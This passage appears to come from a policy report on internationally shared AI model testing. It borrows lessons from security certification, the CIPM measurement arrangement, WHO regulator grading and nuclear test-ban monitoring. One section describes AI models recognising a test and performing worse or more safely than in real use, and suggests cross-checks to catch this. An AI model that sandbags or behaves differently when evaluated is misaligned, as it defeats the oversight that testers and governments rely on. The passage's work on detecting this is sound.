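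Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cyber-defence agency had concluded that tests of individual products were becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and few makers wanted British certificates. Britain kept accepting foreign certificates and said it would keep helping to write the technical requirements. It could rely on foreign certificates because it still had people who understood the tests. Many of the countries that only accept certificates may not have such people.

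### Measurement: earning recognition through comparisons

National measurement institutes maintain their countries' reference standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. Many US regulators used to insist that NIST, the US institute, calibrate the instruments they regulated, even if the manufacturer was abroad. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) explains that this caused delay and expense for foreign companies and extra work for NIST. From the early 1980s, the major trading nations negotiated separate agreements with NIST, but smaller countries didn't trade enough to get its attention.

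Separate agreements would also have become unmanageable. Fifty countries would need 1,225 agreements for every pair to recognise each other. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) saw the problem in 1983 and had begun discussing a central arrangement by 1986, but the national institutes didn't sign one until October 1999. By then, commercial laboratories also needed proof that the institutes were competent, and regional groups of institutes were running their own comparisons.

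An institute earns recognition in four steps:

1. It takes part in comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing.
2. It runs a quality system for its laboratories, and its peers review that system.
3. It declares what it can measure and how accurately. Institutes in its own region review the claim first, and then those in other regions do.
4. If they accept the claim, it goes into a public database, and the other participants recognise the institute's certificates for that measurement.

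The result of a comparison is a "degree of equivalence". If an institute measures *x* and the agreed reference value is *x*ᵣ, then its deviation is:

*d* = *x* − *x*ᵣ

The organisers report *d* together with its uncertainty. Suppose an institute measures a weight as 30 micrograms above the reference value. If the uncertainty is 40 micrograms, the result is consistent with the reference, but if it is only 10 micrograms, the institute has probably overestimated its own accuracy. A comparison therefore tests both an institute's measurement and its estimate of how accurate that measurement is.

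The reference value comes from the comparison itself, so it could be wrong. The arrangement, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), describes it as usually a good approximation to the true value, but not necessarily the best approximation.

The top-level comparisons are normally open only to the most experienced laboratories. Many more can join regional comparisons, and a few laboratories take part in both so that organisers can link the results. Under the CIPM's rules, a degree of equivalence from a regional comparison has the same status as one from the top level. A new institute can therefore earn full recognition without taking part in a top-level comparison.

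The arrangement has spread widely. BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, a page from the international bureau that runs the database, listed 262 participating institutes, 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 recognised capabilities in November 2026. China joined on the first day, Kenya in 2002 and Iran in 2016, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants*. Political rivals can take part because an institute can show how accurately it measures a kilogram without revealing military secrets. But the capabilities remain concentrated, with European institutes holding 44% of them in June 2020, according to the consultancy Mesopartner.

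Small countries can participate cheaply. A country could join as an associate for as little as a tenth of the minimum subscription for full members, which the members raised to a fifth in 2011. They also raised the fees of some long-standing associates that made enough use of the arrangement but chose not to become full members. This deals with free-riding better than a single fee would, because a country pays little at first and more once it benefits.

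The main burden on the leading institutes was the staff time spent organising comparisons and reviewing other institutes' claims. Henson says they expected this work to ease after the first few years. It didn't, because more institutes kept joining and claiming more capabilities. *Recommendations CIPM MRA Review* (2016) called the arrangement a great success but said it still needed significant resources. If experienced AI testers agreed to check newcomers' work, they would face the same growing burden with far fewer staff to share it.

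Measurement institutes can recognise a foreign certificate, but they can't make their own country's regulators accept it. The directors who signed the recognition arrangement committed only their institutes, and the arrangement is not a treaty.

### Nuclear tests: the same data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, and more than 300 now operate. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, where computers and analysts look for events that could be explosions.

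Every member state may receive the raw data and the centre's analysis, however little it pays. Member states share the cost, roughly $130 million a year, on a scale based on the United Nations', so the richest pay most. The centre gives members the evidence and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

A continuous stream of seismic data is useless to a small country without people who can read it. The treaty organisation therefore runs training courses, gives members free analysis software called "NDC-in-a-box", and supplies computer equipment to some national data centres. The EU pays for part of this through voluntary contributions. A government with a few trained seismologists can then check a claim about a suspected test itself instead of having to rely on the United States or Russia.

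The network has detected real tests. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, analysts used ground vibrations to work out its time, place and approximate size within hours. Earthquakes and ordinary explosions also shake the ground, so analysts wanted radioactive evidence too. A station in Japan detected radioactive xenon about eight weeks after the test.

The leading military powers share their stations' data because they need data from other countries' stations. The United States, for example, can't install sensors wherever it likes. It still has its own satellites and sensor networks, and decides what to reveal from them. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network operates anyway, so governments can run shared monitoring without a binding ban.

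In 1976, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a data exchange for monitoring nuclear tests. Governments ran three large trials before they signed the treaty in 1996.

### Models that change within months

The clearest difference between these fields and AI is speed. Common Criteria certificates stay on the public list for five years, whereas Anthropic announced or launched three generations of Mythos between April and September 2026. A government that accepted a foreign certificate for the first generation might soon find that nobody was using that model, which would make a five-year certificate meaningless. Governments agreed on the principles of the measurement arrangement in 1995, and the measurement institutes signed it in 1999. An AI agreement that took as long would begin with rules for models that nobody used any more.

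Recognising the testers makes more sense. The measurement arrangement recognises what an institute can do, and the WHO grades regulators, so neither has to start again whenever a product changes. AI testers could likewise earn recognition for particular kinds of work. Kenya's institute, which graded Swahili replies in the joint tests, might earn it for testing safeguards in Swahili before it had anyone who could build a cyber range.

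Testers' skills also go out of date. SAHPRA (2026), the South African medicines regulator, reported in August that the WHO had confirmed its level 3 status for vaccines, four years after it first reached that level. Four years would be too long to wait in AI, where UK AISI did not exist four years before that report. An AI institute would need a new check at least once a year, and again whenever it moved to a new kind of system, such as from chatbots to agents. These checks would cost much more than those in medicine, and far fewer people could do them.

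### Scores without a unit

Measurement institutes agree on what a kilogram is, but AI testers have no agreed unit of cyber ability. A score of 60% can't be interpreted without knowing the questions, the settings and the number of attempts. Time horizons and CAISI's ability scale each put different models on a common scale, but both depend heavily on the tasks the testers chose.

A practice from medicine could partly solve this problem. Some biological products, such as vaccines, have no simple physical quantity to measure, so the WHO distributes a reference preparation with an assigned number of units, and laboratories compare their own samples with it. A fixed open-weight model could serve as a similar reference for AI. Institutes could all test it periodically to find out whether their results had drifted apart. Every institute could have a perfect copy of the model, which is an advantage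 over a metal weight.

Results that agree can still be wrong, and taking a middle value is riskier in AI testing than in measurement. Errors in weighing can go in either direction, so a value near the middle is a sensible reference. In a test of a dangerous ability, poor elicitation pushes the score down. Suppose four institutes test the same model and get 35%, 36%, 38% and 60%. The middle of these results is 37%, but if the fourth institute found a better prompt and the model didn't cheat, 60% is the best estimate of what the model can do and the other three results are too low.

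The organisers should therefore examine the highest valid score most closely and check whether the other institutes can reproduce it with the same method. They should also include some models with planted abilities, as in the experiment on beginners proposed earlier. With these changes, comparison exercises remain one of the most useful ideas that AI testers can borrow from measurement.

### Models that behave differently under test

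An AI model may recognise a test and perform worse, or more safely, than it would in use. None of the four fields has exactly this problem. In measurement, for example, a weight doesn't behave differently when someone puts it on a scale. But medicines regulators and nuclear test monitors do have to deal with people who cheat. A manufacturer can send a regulator its best samples, and a country can try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

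Medicines regulators inspect factories and watch for harm after approval. Nuclear monitors use several kinds of sensor because fooling all of them at once is harder than fooling one. AI testers could likewise compare test scores with a model's internal activations, transcripts of ordinary use and reports of incidents. If a model refused to write attack code in the test but wrote it for customers, the transcripts could show testers that the test had missed this behaviour.

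So the principle applies to AI too, but it is harder to follow with a closed model, because only the developer can provide the activations and most of the transcripts of real use. The test-ban network sends its evidence to every member, whereas the best evidence about a closed model's behaviour usually stays with its developer.

### A few owners, and what might make them share

Nuclear monitoring works because an explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whether or not the government responsible wants them to know. An unreleased AI model produces no such signal. Countries could pool incident reports and test results for public models, give every member access to the data, and train poorer members to use it, as they do under the nuclear test-ban treaty, but they couldn't learn this way what a model on a private server can do.

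Belfield finds the nuclear comparison more useful for computing power than for models. The largest training runs need enormous data centres and scarce chips that are hard to hide. Each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national AI rules and promote shared benefits, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that meet its standards.

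This would give governments something to bargain with. But it assumes that progress will keep requiring huge concentrations of computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. It also leaves most of the power with the few countries that control the chips and, like Shavit's check, wouldn't show what a finished model can do.

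Measurement and software security are better guides to how sharing starts. In both fields, national requirements came first. Companies had to repeat tests or calibrations in one country after another, which gave them and their governments a reason to accept results from abroad. Frontier model developers have few duplicate tests to eliminate, because hardly any governments require outside evaluation.

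Suppose ten countries each required a four-week test before a model could go on sale. A developer that took the tests one after another would wait 40 weeks, so it would have a strong reason to offer access to one or two trusted institutes if the other governments accepted their findings. If only one small country required the test, the developer could leave that market. Medicines regulators have the same kind of bargaining power, because a company has to submit its evidence to sell its product.

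Mutual recognition is therefore more likely to follow national testing laws than to replace them. A new law would also need competent testers, because otherwise developers could face many poor tests in place of a single good one. Governments can train those testers now, before they have any power to demand access to closed models, through work on open-weight models, regional comparisons and placements at experienced institutes.
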